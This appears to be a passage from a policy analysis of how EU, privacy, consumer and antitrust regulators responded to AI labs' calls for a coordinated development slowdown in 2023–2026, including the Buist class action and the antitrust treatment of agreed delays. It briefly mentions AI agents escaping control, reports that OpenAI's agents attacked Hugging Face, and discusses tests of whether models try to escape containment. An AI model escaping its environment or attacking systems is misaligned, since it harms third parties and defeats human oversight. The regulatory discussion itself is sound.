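Von der Leyen had relied on developers' warnings before. In her State of the Union address of September 2023, she quoted a statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She wanted the AI Act passed, an international panel of experts to advise on the technology, and access to Europe's supercomputers for AI start-ups training models, but she did not propose a slowdown. The 2023 warning was at least as grave as the one in 2026. The main difference in 2026 was that the heads of the labs were also asking to go slower.

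By 2025 she was urging Europe to go faster. That February in Paris, she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was about action. She mentioned that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. In 2026 she would give rapid progress as her reason for slowing down, but in Paris she wanted to "accelerate Europe". She also said that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs", as quoted in Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. In her address that September, she called European AI essential to the continent's future independence.

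The change in 2026 was large but incomplete. Von der Leyen no longer thought that Europe had to build the leading models, yet the European Commission's progress report, also titled *State of the Union 2026* (2026), still included AI among the industries in which Europe could lead. The Commission was also promoting "gigafactories", large computing centres where European start-ups could train advanced models. These plans are compatible with a slowdown as long as the start-ups stay behind the frontier, but if one caught up, von der Leyen would have to ask it to slow down too.

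Von der Leyen was also easing regulation. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), she told the Parliament that "speed is of the essence" in today's economy. She said that 12 "omnibus" proposals, each of which amends several laws at once to simplify them, were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year.

In one of these packages, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal allowed a delay until December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

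Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, considered this hypocritical. He told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission worked with the technology industry to deregulate. The charge is weaker for frontier models, because the postponed duties cover how banks, employers and manufacturers use AI. The proposal left the systemic-risk duties for the most capable models on their original timetable, so a lab training its next model would have gained almost nothing from the delay.

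Slowing AI development and delaying the Commission's rules for using AI could support each other. If officials and standards bodies need more time, a slowdown would give it to them. But the Commission could propose legislation to delay its own rules, whereas it depended on the labs to slow development. If it got only the delay, the rules would fall further behind the technology.

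## Why other privacy and consumer regulators preferred to apply existing law

Unlike von der Leyen's Commission, which can propose new laws, most privacy and consumer regulators have to work with the laws they already enforce. In 2023 they usually responded to generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) by insisting that those laws covered it. Hardly any of them argued against a development pause itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor came closest, doubting that limiting a technology ever fully works. Ireland's commissioner warned only against hasty bans on chatbots, while a senior British official and Ontario's commissioner discussed the open letter without taking a side.

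### Rules that already cover AI

Twelve days after the date of the open letter, Stephen Almond, the executive director of regulatory risk at Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mentioned its call for a six-month moratorium in the ICO's *Generative AI* (2023). He then urged readers to "take a step back" and consider what happens to people's data. He asked developers only to think about their use of data, which they could do without stopping work. Anyone who read only the news coverage, such as Euronews' *'No excuse' for AI developers to get data privacy wrong*, might have thought he supported the pause.

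Almond said there "really can be no excuse" for getting privacy wrong, and gave developers eight questions to answer. A developer has to know its legal ground for using personal data, who is responsible for that data, how it will inform people and how it will keep the data secure. It must collect only what its stated purpose requires, and must be able to respond when people ask to see, correct or erase their data. If AI alone makes a decision with serious effects on someone, that person has further rights. The developer must also assess the risks before it processes any personal data, including publicly available web data.

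Strictly applied, these rules could restrict developers more than the open letter would have. A developer without a lawful ground for using personal data may not use it at all, however weak its model, and the prohibition has no end date. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, came close to saying this in a speech on 1 June 2023 (Wiewiórowski, *ENISA Annual Privacy Forum*). He argued that a company cannot use the size of its datasets as a reason to refuse to tell people which of their data it holds, or the cost of retraining as a reason to refuse to stop using that data. If developers have no clear answers, he said, the technology "might not be mature enough to process personal data".

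Almond also had good reason to consider how companies use a model as well as how capable it is. In the ICO's *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023), he compared a cinema's customer service chatbot with one at a sexual health clinic. Both could run on the same model, so a limit on the power of new models would apply equally to both, even though a leak from the clinic would do much more harm.

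American agencies relied on consumer and civil rights law. In April 2023, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that their existing powers applied to AI as they did to other practices. The four signatories led the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the FTC. They noted that a lender could not excuse a breach of credit law by arguing that its software was too complex, opaque or new, and that the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said in a press release that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The joint statement had no legal force of its own and did not address a development pause.

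Other regulators said much the same. Switzerland's data-protection commissioner responded to the debate over moratoriums and bans with advice to users and companies, according to datenrecht.ch. The FTC's Rebecca Slaughter told a symposium in Japan that "AI is not a law-free zone", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium*. In June 2023, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* confirmed that current law applied even while countries worked on new AI laws. The authorities noted that Italy had suspended ChatGPT and then let it return, but did not ask for a wider halt.

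Some of these officials wanted to avoid repeating an earlier mistake. Samuel Levine, the FTC's head of consumer protection, suspected that technology companies were hoping for the leniency of the early 2000s, when the agency thought self-regulation was working. He promised in Axios' *FTC consumer chief fires warning on false AI claims* (2024) that the FTC would not hold back because a technology was new. Britain's information commissioner, John Edwards, said that regulators had failed to act in time on social media and would not do so again. He also rejected separate regulations for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Vows to Safeguard Privacy in AI Era*.

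However, Edwards (2024) claimed too much for the law he enforces. In *No regulatory wild west*, he replied to the complaint that digital products escape the kind of checks that medicines and aircraft go through by saying that "digital products are no different". A drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, whereas an AI developer usually assesses its own privacy risks and releases the product without asking the ICO.

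The law's requirements were also unclear. When Edwards gave that speech in May 2024, his office had just begun consulting on how people could exercise their rights over training data, more than a year after Almond told developers that they had "a clear roadmap".

### Bans that might not stand up

Helen Dixon, then Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner, told a Bloomberg conference on 20 April 2023, three weeks after Italy's order against ChatGPT, that it was better to discuss regulation than to rush "into prohibitions that really aren't going to stand up". According to Reuters' *Irish data regulator warns against rushing into chatbot bans* (2023), she was talking about generative AI products such as ChatGPT. Computing's *Ireland's DPC against banning chatbots* reported her remark alongside the call by Elon Musk and others for slower development, but Dixon did not mention that call in the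 remarks it quoted.

She did not explain what "stand up" meant. She may well have meant in court, since a company can challenge a ban, and a regulator who has not gathered the facts may lose. At the same conference she defended her office's slow investigations by saying that fact-finding and fair procedures take time, according to RTÉ's *Time is right for converstiton about AI regulation*. But she also said the debate extended to thousands of ChatGPT equivalents, so she may have meant that banning one would achieve little.

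Germany's data-protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, was less doubtful. He said that same month that Germany could in principle block ChatGPT too, though state authorities would decide, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Germany in principle could block Chat-GPT if needed*. Dixon and Kelber could both be right, because a regulator may have the power to ban something and still use that power badly.

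The risk of losing in court is a good reason for a regulator to prepare a ban carefully, but a weaker reason to reject a development pause. Regulators would not have to stretch their existing powers to enforce a pause if a parliament passed a law requiring one, and the labs would have no order to challenge if they stopped voluntarily.

Dixon's other reason was that her office was still trying to understand large language models and where their training data came from. That is a sensible reason to delay a ban, but it could equally support the open letter, because a regulator who does not yet understand the technology cannot be confident that existing law controls it and may want developers to wait. Learning can also take a long time when the technology keeps changing. In December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was in talks with global technology companies about agents and model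 training, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

### Lost benefits and the difficulty of stopping

Regulators also worried about losing AI's potential benefits. The ICO cited research suggesting that generative AI could become a £1 trillion market within a decade, and Edwards pointed to progress in healthcare, productivity and transport. Wiewiórowski said it would be "unsound to renounce the benefits" of AI.

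This is a reasonable objection to banning a chatbot, because people who already use it would lose it. It is also a serious objection to an indefinite halt. But the pause proposed in 2023 would have left existing models in use, so it might only have delayed most of the benefits. None of these officials estimated the harm from such a delay, and a privacy regulator is not especially well placed to do so.

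Wiewiórowski's argument about practicality bears more directly on a development pause. He said that limiting technological development "has never been fully successful", citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. He thought the means of developing AI would be far harder to control, because anyone could rent computing power and start from free software and public data.

He also mentioned low-rank adaptation, a technique that makes it much cheaper to adjust an existing model. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. To adjust a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns directly, a developer has to train $d \times k$ numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves the table as it is and adds a correction, which the developer makes by multiplying two much thinner tables. These contain only

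$$r(d+k)$$

numbers, where $r$ is small. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

But someone has to train the original model first, and training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Although low-rank adaptation makes it hard to control what people do with models they can download, it does not make it much harder to find the few companies the letter was about, those training the most powerful models. "Fully successful" is also a demanding standard. Few people would call the Non-Proliferation Treaty useless just because it has not kept every country from building nuclear weapons.

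*Keynote panel remarks by Patricia Kosseim, Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (Kosseim, 2023) had given more hopeful examples six days earlier. Kosseim recalled that the international community had decided to ban human cloning, and that it allows some research on human-animal chimeras, organisms with cells from both, but only up to a certain stage of development. The limit on chimera research resembles a pause at a set level of AI capability, since research may continue below it. Embryo laboratories may find such a limit easier to keep, though, because they do not compete for commercial dominance in quite the same way.

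Wiewiórowski did not oppose every prohibition. He said that banning certain uses of AI was "a different question", and he approved of the bans in the draft AI Act, such as the one on social scoring.

Tom Tugendhat, then Britain's security minister, gave the bluntest rejection of a halt that spring, saying of calls to stop AI development that the "genie won't go back in the bottle". RTÉ reported his speech in the same article as Dixon's remarks, which were about how to regulate AI rather than whether anyone could stop it.

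### Two joint statements in 2025

By 2025 many privacy regulators were putting more emphasis on helping companies comply. On 11 February, at an event held alongside the AI summit in Paris, the authorities of Australia, France (the CNIL), Ireland, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the CNIL's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025). Twenty authorities signed the statement in Seoul on 17 September. The CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) lists the new signatories as Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Luxembourg, Macao, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

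The signatories observed that AI was changing "at a very fast pace" and concluded that citizens and businesses needed legal certainty. They promised to "secure space for innovation" where AI depends on processing data, and suggested measures including regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product with advice from the regulator. They wanted developers to protect privacy from the planning stage onward, but did not ask anyone to halt. Edwards, one of the original five signatories, had already said that his office was moving away from being "the regulator of no".

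Italy had ordered the best-known halt of 2023, and Hong Kong's Chung had come close to supporting a development pause. Chung now said that her office would "promote the development of AI in Hong Kong", according to PCPD's *Promote the Development of AI Deepen International Exchanges and Cooperation* (2025). The statement they signed did not limit anyone's powers, so it did not rule out a future order from either regulator.

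One commitment fits poorly with the claim that developers had no excuse. The signatories promised to build a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for training AI on personal data, and said that clear standards "should be developed". The lawful ground had been the first of Almond's eight questions in April 2023. Although some uncertainty is normal in a law made of general principles, and regulators often settle the details case by case, here they were still working out which answers to accept while developers trained one model after another.

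### A pause on their own work

Privacy enforcers were much more direct when Congress considered pausing enforcement. In June 2025, the head of California's privacy agency wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the budget bill's ten-year enforcement moratorium, which the Senate later removed. The attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont also signed the letter (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025).

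The signatories argued that the moratorium would take away existing rights. More than a dozen states, for example, let people opt out of automated processing that leads to decisions with significant legal effects. Congress was not offering a federal law in exchange, so the bill would have left a gap. The signatories also thought that states could respond quickly to new threats, and cited Colorado, which had extended its privacy law to data from people's nervous systems. They answered the complaint that companies would face fifty conflicting sets of rules by saying that states copied and consulted one another, and that regulators from seven states had formed a consortium.

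These regulators oppose suspending enforcement because it would remove the protection they think existing law gives people while AI develops. A development pause would leave that protection in place, so a regulator can oppose suspending enforcement without having an opinion on a pause.

The signatories of the 2023 open letter and the state enforcers both worried that AI was changing faster than the protections against it. The signatories wanted to hold back the technology until safeguards were ready, while the enforcers wanted to keep adapting the safeguards as the technology changed. The enforcers had an interest in keeping their own powers, but they were right about the gap, since the bill contained nothing to fill it.

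Lawmakers can also weaken a law without suspending it. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), campaigners warned that proposed EU reforms would put AI companies' interests above citizens' rights. The privacy activist Max Schrems said that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. Schrems campaigns against such changes and may be describing the worst case. But if legislators relax existing law, regulators who promise to apply it can offer less protection.

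### Laws written before AI agents

Legislators wrote privacy and consumer law mainly to deal with companies that misuse data or treat customers badly, and probably did not have escaping AI systems in mind. This was a practical problem by September 2026, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. White also reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A privacy regulator could investigate the security failure if an escaped agent copied customer records, but data-protection law might hardly apply if the agent hijacked computers only for their processing power.

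In April 2023, FTC commissioner Bedoya (2023) replied to this kind of worry in *Early Thoughts on Generative AI*, speaking only for himself. He conceded that some developers admitted to being a little scared of their models, and that developers often could not predict or explain what the models did. For example, OpenAI's engineers removed non-English websites from GPT-2's training data, but about 10 megabytes of French slipped through and the model learned to translate some of it. Bedoya compared the situation to launching the iPhone without knowing what it could do, and said consumer protection authorities had never faced anything like it.

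But he argued that unpredictability "is rarely a legally cognizable defense". The FTC had often acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, and had not responded well when they pleaded that their product was a black box. This argument has become stronger since 2023. Anthropic would find it difficult to claim that nobody could have foreseen a swarm of agents after Amodei's public warnings about them.

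Timing is a bigger problem for Bedoya's argument. Consumer law works best when a company has sold or released something and people can show how it hurt them. The FTC can also act when harm is only likely, but its staff would struggle to show that harm is likely from a model that a lab has not released. If the harm were as large as Amodei fears, a penalty afterwards would be of little use.

Bedoya's second answer was that he did not see the existential threats that others saw. He worried that talk of them would distract people from the automated systems that already help decide who gets parole, a job, a loan or hospital treatment. He also feared that companies would use safety as a reason for secrecy, as OpenAI had done when it cited both competition and safety for withholding details of GPT-4. He was right about GPT-4, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI cited the dangers of AI when they promised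 access to outside evaluators. Fear of the technology can therefore also lead to more openness, at least towards selected experts.

Bedoya never claimed that existing law was enough. Asked by his own speech whether he supported stronger statutory protections, he answered "Absolutely".

Kosseim gave more weight to the warnings about losing control. She worried that regulators who exaggerated the risks would lose credibility, but she also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on machines that might improve themselves beyond human control. She thought "we have to do both": agree internationally on limits that nobody should cross, and regulate permissible uses locally. She did not think existing law was sufficient even for local uses. The proposed federal AI law would not cover Ontario's public sector, and she asked the province to write binding rules.

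## Why US competition officials distrust a slowdown agreed between companies

On 15 September 2026, within three days of Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described this as the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed the idea. Ferguson did not name Anthropic. He was giving his personal opinion and noted that the president would set federal AI policy, so his remarks did not commit the FTC or the administration.

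### What the officials said

Ferguson thought the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The antitrust exemption they sought made him more suspicious, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* interpreted him as doubting their sincerity.

The combination worried him because regulation could remove the usual weakness of cartels, which is competition from outsiders. Suppose four leading labs agree to hold back their models. A fifth lab that has not joined can keep improving its own and take their customers, so the agreement will probably collapse. But if a new law also makes the fifth lab slow down, or requires audits it cannot afford, the four are much safer from competition. An exemption without any regulation might even help challengers, since they could catch up while the leaders waited.

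Even a company sincerely concerned about safety would ask for the same two things. A slowdown that outsiders can ignore does little for safety, because a lab outside the agreement may build the dangerous model. Ferguson had good reason to look closely at the combination, but it fits an honest safety plan as well as it fits a cartel. The details of the rules would be better evidence of which it is. For example, a limit that applies only to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups.

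In October the administration used a harsher phrase, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps rivals away. It is unclear from the headline whether the phrase came from a competition enforcer or a political adviser.

Law360 also described the companies as seeking a "broad exemption" from Congress and federal regulators. Amodei had asked in his essay only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That waiver would not let companies agree to limit the rate of progress, which his plan also requires. Either he needs a broader exemption than he described, or the government has to set the limits itself.

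Other officials were more open to cooperation. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, discussed collaboration between AI companies at a conference in Washington. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that he was willing to consider "creative solutions", provided his division could still crack down on unlawful collaboration. He would not comment on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, which Bloomberg had recently reported. In September, a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported.

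Still, American officials tended to see rivalry between labs as a success. According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that their models overtook one another every week. In a 2025 speech, Gail Slater, who ran the antitrust division before Assefi, called open competition one of the "cornerstones of American economic success." An official who thinks this way will see the speed that worries Amodei as a sign that the market is working.

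### How the law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read to mean unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement between at least two separate companies, so a company that slows down on its own does not break this rule. OpenAI did not need an exemption to halt its training in September, and Anthropic could delay its next model by five years if its shareholders accepted the delay.

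An agreement to slow development can restrain output even if no company sells fewer subscriptions. AI companies compete largely by offering better models for much the same monthly price. If they agree to withhold improvements, customers get less for their money, as they would if a town's bakers agreed to sell smaller loaves at the same price.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to slow the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled that year, so no court ruled at trial on whether such an agreement violated antitrust law.

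Courts judge agreements between rivals in two main ways. They treat some as illegal outright, or "per se". These are mostly naked restraints, in which rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output without producing anything together. A plaintiff has to prove that such an agreement existed, but not that it harmed competition, and the companies cannot defend it by arguing that their prices were fair or their motives good. The Justice Department can also prosecute these agreements as crimes.

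Most other agreements get case-by-case weighing, called the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved that benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

If the companies get past the third step, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

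Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defence to make. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress.

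Amodei's reason for coordination resembles the engineers' argument. He thinks competitive pressure makes labs move faster than is safe, and a judge could reply that this is an objection to competition itself. Arguing that AI threatens bystanders as well as customers would not help much, because a badly designed bridge also endangers both.

An anonymous antitrust expert made a similar point in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The expert thought the 1978 ruling arguably prevented officials from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit. The expert also considered such balancing beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and feared that accepting safety as a reason would allow many other social goals to be used the same way. On this view, Ferguson's office could not approve a slowdown just because it believed the danger was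 real.

### A year's delay and a shared safety test

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed not to release a new model for a year, their pact would count as an agreement under antitrust law because they are separate companies. It would restrict the main thing they compete on and would not be part of any joint project. A plaintiff would call this a naked restraint, and might well win on that basis without proving that any customer was worse off.

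A court might hesitate to apply the stricter rule to such an unfamiliar arrangement. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff would point out that four of the leading developers had kept better models from their customers for a year. The labs would answer that the delay prevented a disaster, but the court might refuse to consider that argument. They could put the same point in terms of competition, arguing that customers want AI they can trust and that an accident would ruin the market for everyone. The plaintiff would then suggest a less restrictive alternative, such as a shared safety test.

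Now suppose the same four companies agree only on the test. Each lab checks whether its new model tries to escape from a sealed environment, publishes the score, and decides for itself when to release the model. This agreement would almost certainly be weighed case by case. The test might delay some releases by a few weeks, but it would let buyers compare models on safety and give labs a reason to compete on it. The companies would be in a strong legal position, especially if they let other developers use the test and did not share their release dates with each other.

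The intermediate case, in which the four also promise not to release any model that fails, is hard because the test becomes a limit on output. The effect of that limit depends on the pass mark. If every current model fails and nobody knows how to build one that would pass, the labs have agreed to an indefinite delay. The thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would raise this problem if companies adopted them by agreement.

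Companies can also use a safety standard to exclude a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to protect the leading producer of steel conduit from antitrust liability. Frontier labs could similarly write a test that their own models pass and a newcomer's fail. One of the Chamber's experts had this history in mind when warning against a general exemption.

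### The class action

Four subscribers took the question to court on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Stan reported that they want an injunction, a jury trial and triple damages.

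The plaintiffs say that the companies made an agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' endorsements as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that deciding to go ahead without one proves intent.

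That last argument seems unfair. Companies that ask for permission may just be careful, and fewer would ask if courts treated the request as a confession. Altman's words also don't clearly support the plaintiffs. In Huamani's fuller quotation, Altman had just welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, and said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He could have meant shared tests or outside evaluators rather than slower development.

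The plaintiffs' first difficulty is therefore showing that the companies agreed to slow down. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. A public proposal, several endorsements and weeks of private talks go beyond similar behaviour. But Amodei never specified how slow the companies should go, so it is hard to say what the others accepted. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not mention it among OpenAI's partners. The plaintiffs had no internal documents when they filed, but if the case survives long enough for them to get some, minutes of the private talks could settle whether there was an agreement.

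The second difficulty is harm. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown reduces the value of a paid subscription. Suppose competition would make a subscription worth $g$ dollars more each month than the month before, and an agreement freezes it for $n$ months. The subscriber loses $g$ in the first month, $2g$ in the second and so on, which adds up to

$$g\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If companies agree to a one-year freeze and each subscriber loses 50 cents in the first month, $1 in the second, and so on, the total loss is $39 per subscriber. US antitrust law triples damages, which raises the figure to $117 per subscriber, or about $1.2 billion for ten million subscribers. With that much money at stake, even a weak lawsuit could make companies reluctant to cooperate.

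But the plaintiffs would have to prove $g$, which requires showing how fast the labs would have improved without the agreement. And six days after the essay, $n$ was close to zero. An injunction is more realistic than damages, because the plaintiffs would need to show only that the agreement threatens to harm them.

Huamani quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, as saying that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements. His clients complain that their chatbots will improve too slowly, which is consistent with his warning if the objection is to who decides on a slowdown. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not mind the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

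The court had apparently not ruled in the case by early December 2026. The complaint's claims are still allegations by private citizens, and neither the FTC nor the Justice Department is a party.

### Whether one lab can slow down alone

At a Senate hearing on the same day as Ferguson's speech, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had a suggestion for AI executives who fear that they are about to destroy the world: "how about, stop" (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Cruz is a legislator, not a regulator, but he was right about the law, which lets each company stop whenever it likes.

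The companies reply that stopping alone would achieve little. A lab that spends three extra months on safety alone loses customers and perhaps staff, but everyone benefits, because an escaped AI agent can attack people who never used the lab's products. Each lab may therefore release its model early even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited. A cautious lab may also lose the lead to a less cautious one, which could make the world less safe. Altman and Brockman made a similar argument when they complained about the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own halt.

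The best argument for coordination is that competition does little to prevent harm to people who are not customers, which is why governments do not rely on it alone to control pollution. Officials who simply praise competition do not answer this argument.

But governments usually limit pollution by law rather than letting the largest polluters agree among themselves how much to produce. One of the Chamber's experts made this argument against an exemption, saying that major developers' incentives do not lead them to protect the public and that the best policy was regulation in advance. If competition erodes caution, somebody needs to restrain all the labs at once, but that could be the government rather than the labs themselves.

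### Cooperation without a new exemption

Even without such a law, companies can cooperate more than the debate implies. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that they already have several ways to coordinate, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse, arguing that companies could structure their safety talks without one. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies.

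The main options differ in what they protect:

| Route | What it offers | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Would it cover a one-year delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's current view of a plan | No | Only if the agency accepted the delay |
| Standards body | A forum for writing shared tests, with some legal protection for the body itself | No | Poor fit |
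| Joint research under a 1993 law | Case-by-case weighing and, after notice to the agencies, no triple damages | No | Poor fit, because it covers work that companies do together |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence for conduct that the government approves and supervises | It gives companies a defence | Untested |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever Congress decides | Yes, within its terms | Only if Congress says so |

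The first three routes are probably enough for a shared safety test. Companies get a review letter by describing their plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert told the Chamber that this process suited the problem well, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another wanted the agencies to answer promptly. Otherwise, a new model may come out before the letter arrives.

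The agencies had also been considering broader guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and from February to April 2026 they asked the public whether to issue new guidance. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) is a response to that inquiry. New guidelines could explain how to run a shared test without sharing business plans.

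These routes offer much less for an agreed delay. A review letter would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. The companies therefore have an honest reason to want an exemption if they really intend to limit the speed of development together. "Existing law is enough" is a good answer to their request for safety talks, but not to the rest of Amodei's plan.

Earlier in 2026, some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but it seems not to have survived the negotiations. Congress did pass a narrow exemption in 2015, which let companies share information about cyber threats without fear of antitrust claims. That law is a reasonable model for sharing warnings about escaped agents, but it did not cover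 joint decisions to hold back products.

By mid-September an exemption faced more political opposition. Cruz thought the AI executives wanted to "lock in our monopoly status", and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley said he would never consent to an exemption for three or four of history's most powerful companies. The Chamber's experts worried more about competence than about motives. One doubted Congress would produce a coherent exemption, and another feared that new technology would soon make it obsolete.

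A slowdown ordered by government would avoid the main antitrust problem. If a statute limits how fast each lab may develop AI, the labs have not agreed on anything, and complying with the statute does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The labs could also lobby for the statute together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961.

This would not satisfy Ferguson, who was suspicious of the regulations as well as the exemption. A statute can shut out newcomers more effectively than any private agreement. But legislators could at least hear from those newcomers before setting the limits, and a court could review how officials applied them.

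### Competition authorities in Europe and Britain

In mid-September, at about the time von der Leyen backed a slowdown, the EU's antitrust chief also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360. The argument about competition is close to Zuckerberg's and has the same weakness, but the concern about regulation makes the chief's position more convincing, since regulation can deal with harms that competition doesn't prevent.

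European law is more explicit than the Sherman Act about slowing technology down. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty mentions agreements that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

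The carmakers in that case, like those the United States sued in 1969, were accused of holding back technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies propose to hold back technology that they say endangers it. This difference might matter more in Europe than in the United States, because Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress. The companies would have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. A common test might meet those conditions. A year without new models would be hard to justify as indispensable, since a regulator could ask why each lab did not just improve its containment.

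Britain's Competition and Markets Authority does not appear to have taken a public position on the slowdown. British law has a similar prohibition and similar exceptions, which the authority has already applied generously to climate change, another danger that companies impose on everyone. In guidance from 2023, it said it would count the benefits of some climate agreements to all UK consumers, not just the companies' own customers, and invited businesses to discuss their plans informally. If the authority took the same approach to AI, labs could present a joint safety plan and argue that it protects people who never use their products, the argument that American engineers were not allowed to make in 1978.

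## What regulators mean when they say developers' aims are unclear

When Ferguson doubted AI companies' reasons for wanting an antitrust exemption, he was questioning their motives. Privacy regulators also complain that developers' aims are unclear, but they usually mean something else. Officials make three different complaints in much the same words:

1. Developers do not specify what they will use personal data for. Britain's ICO made this complaint in 2024 about companies that give their purpose as "developing a generative AI model".
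2. Developers do not disclose their data or methods. Chung made this complaint in the South China Morning Post in 2023.
3. Developers may have hidden reasons for asking for rules or a slowdown. This was Ferguson's complaint.

A company could answer any one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, it could list every website it copied without explaining why it wanted the text. It could also disclose all its data and explain its purpose precisely, but still ask for a slowdown mainly to protect its lead.

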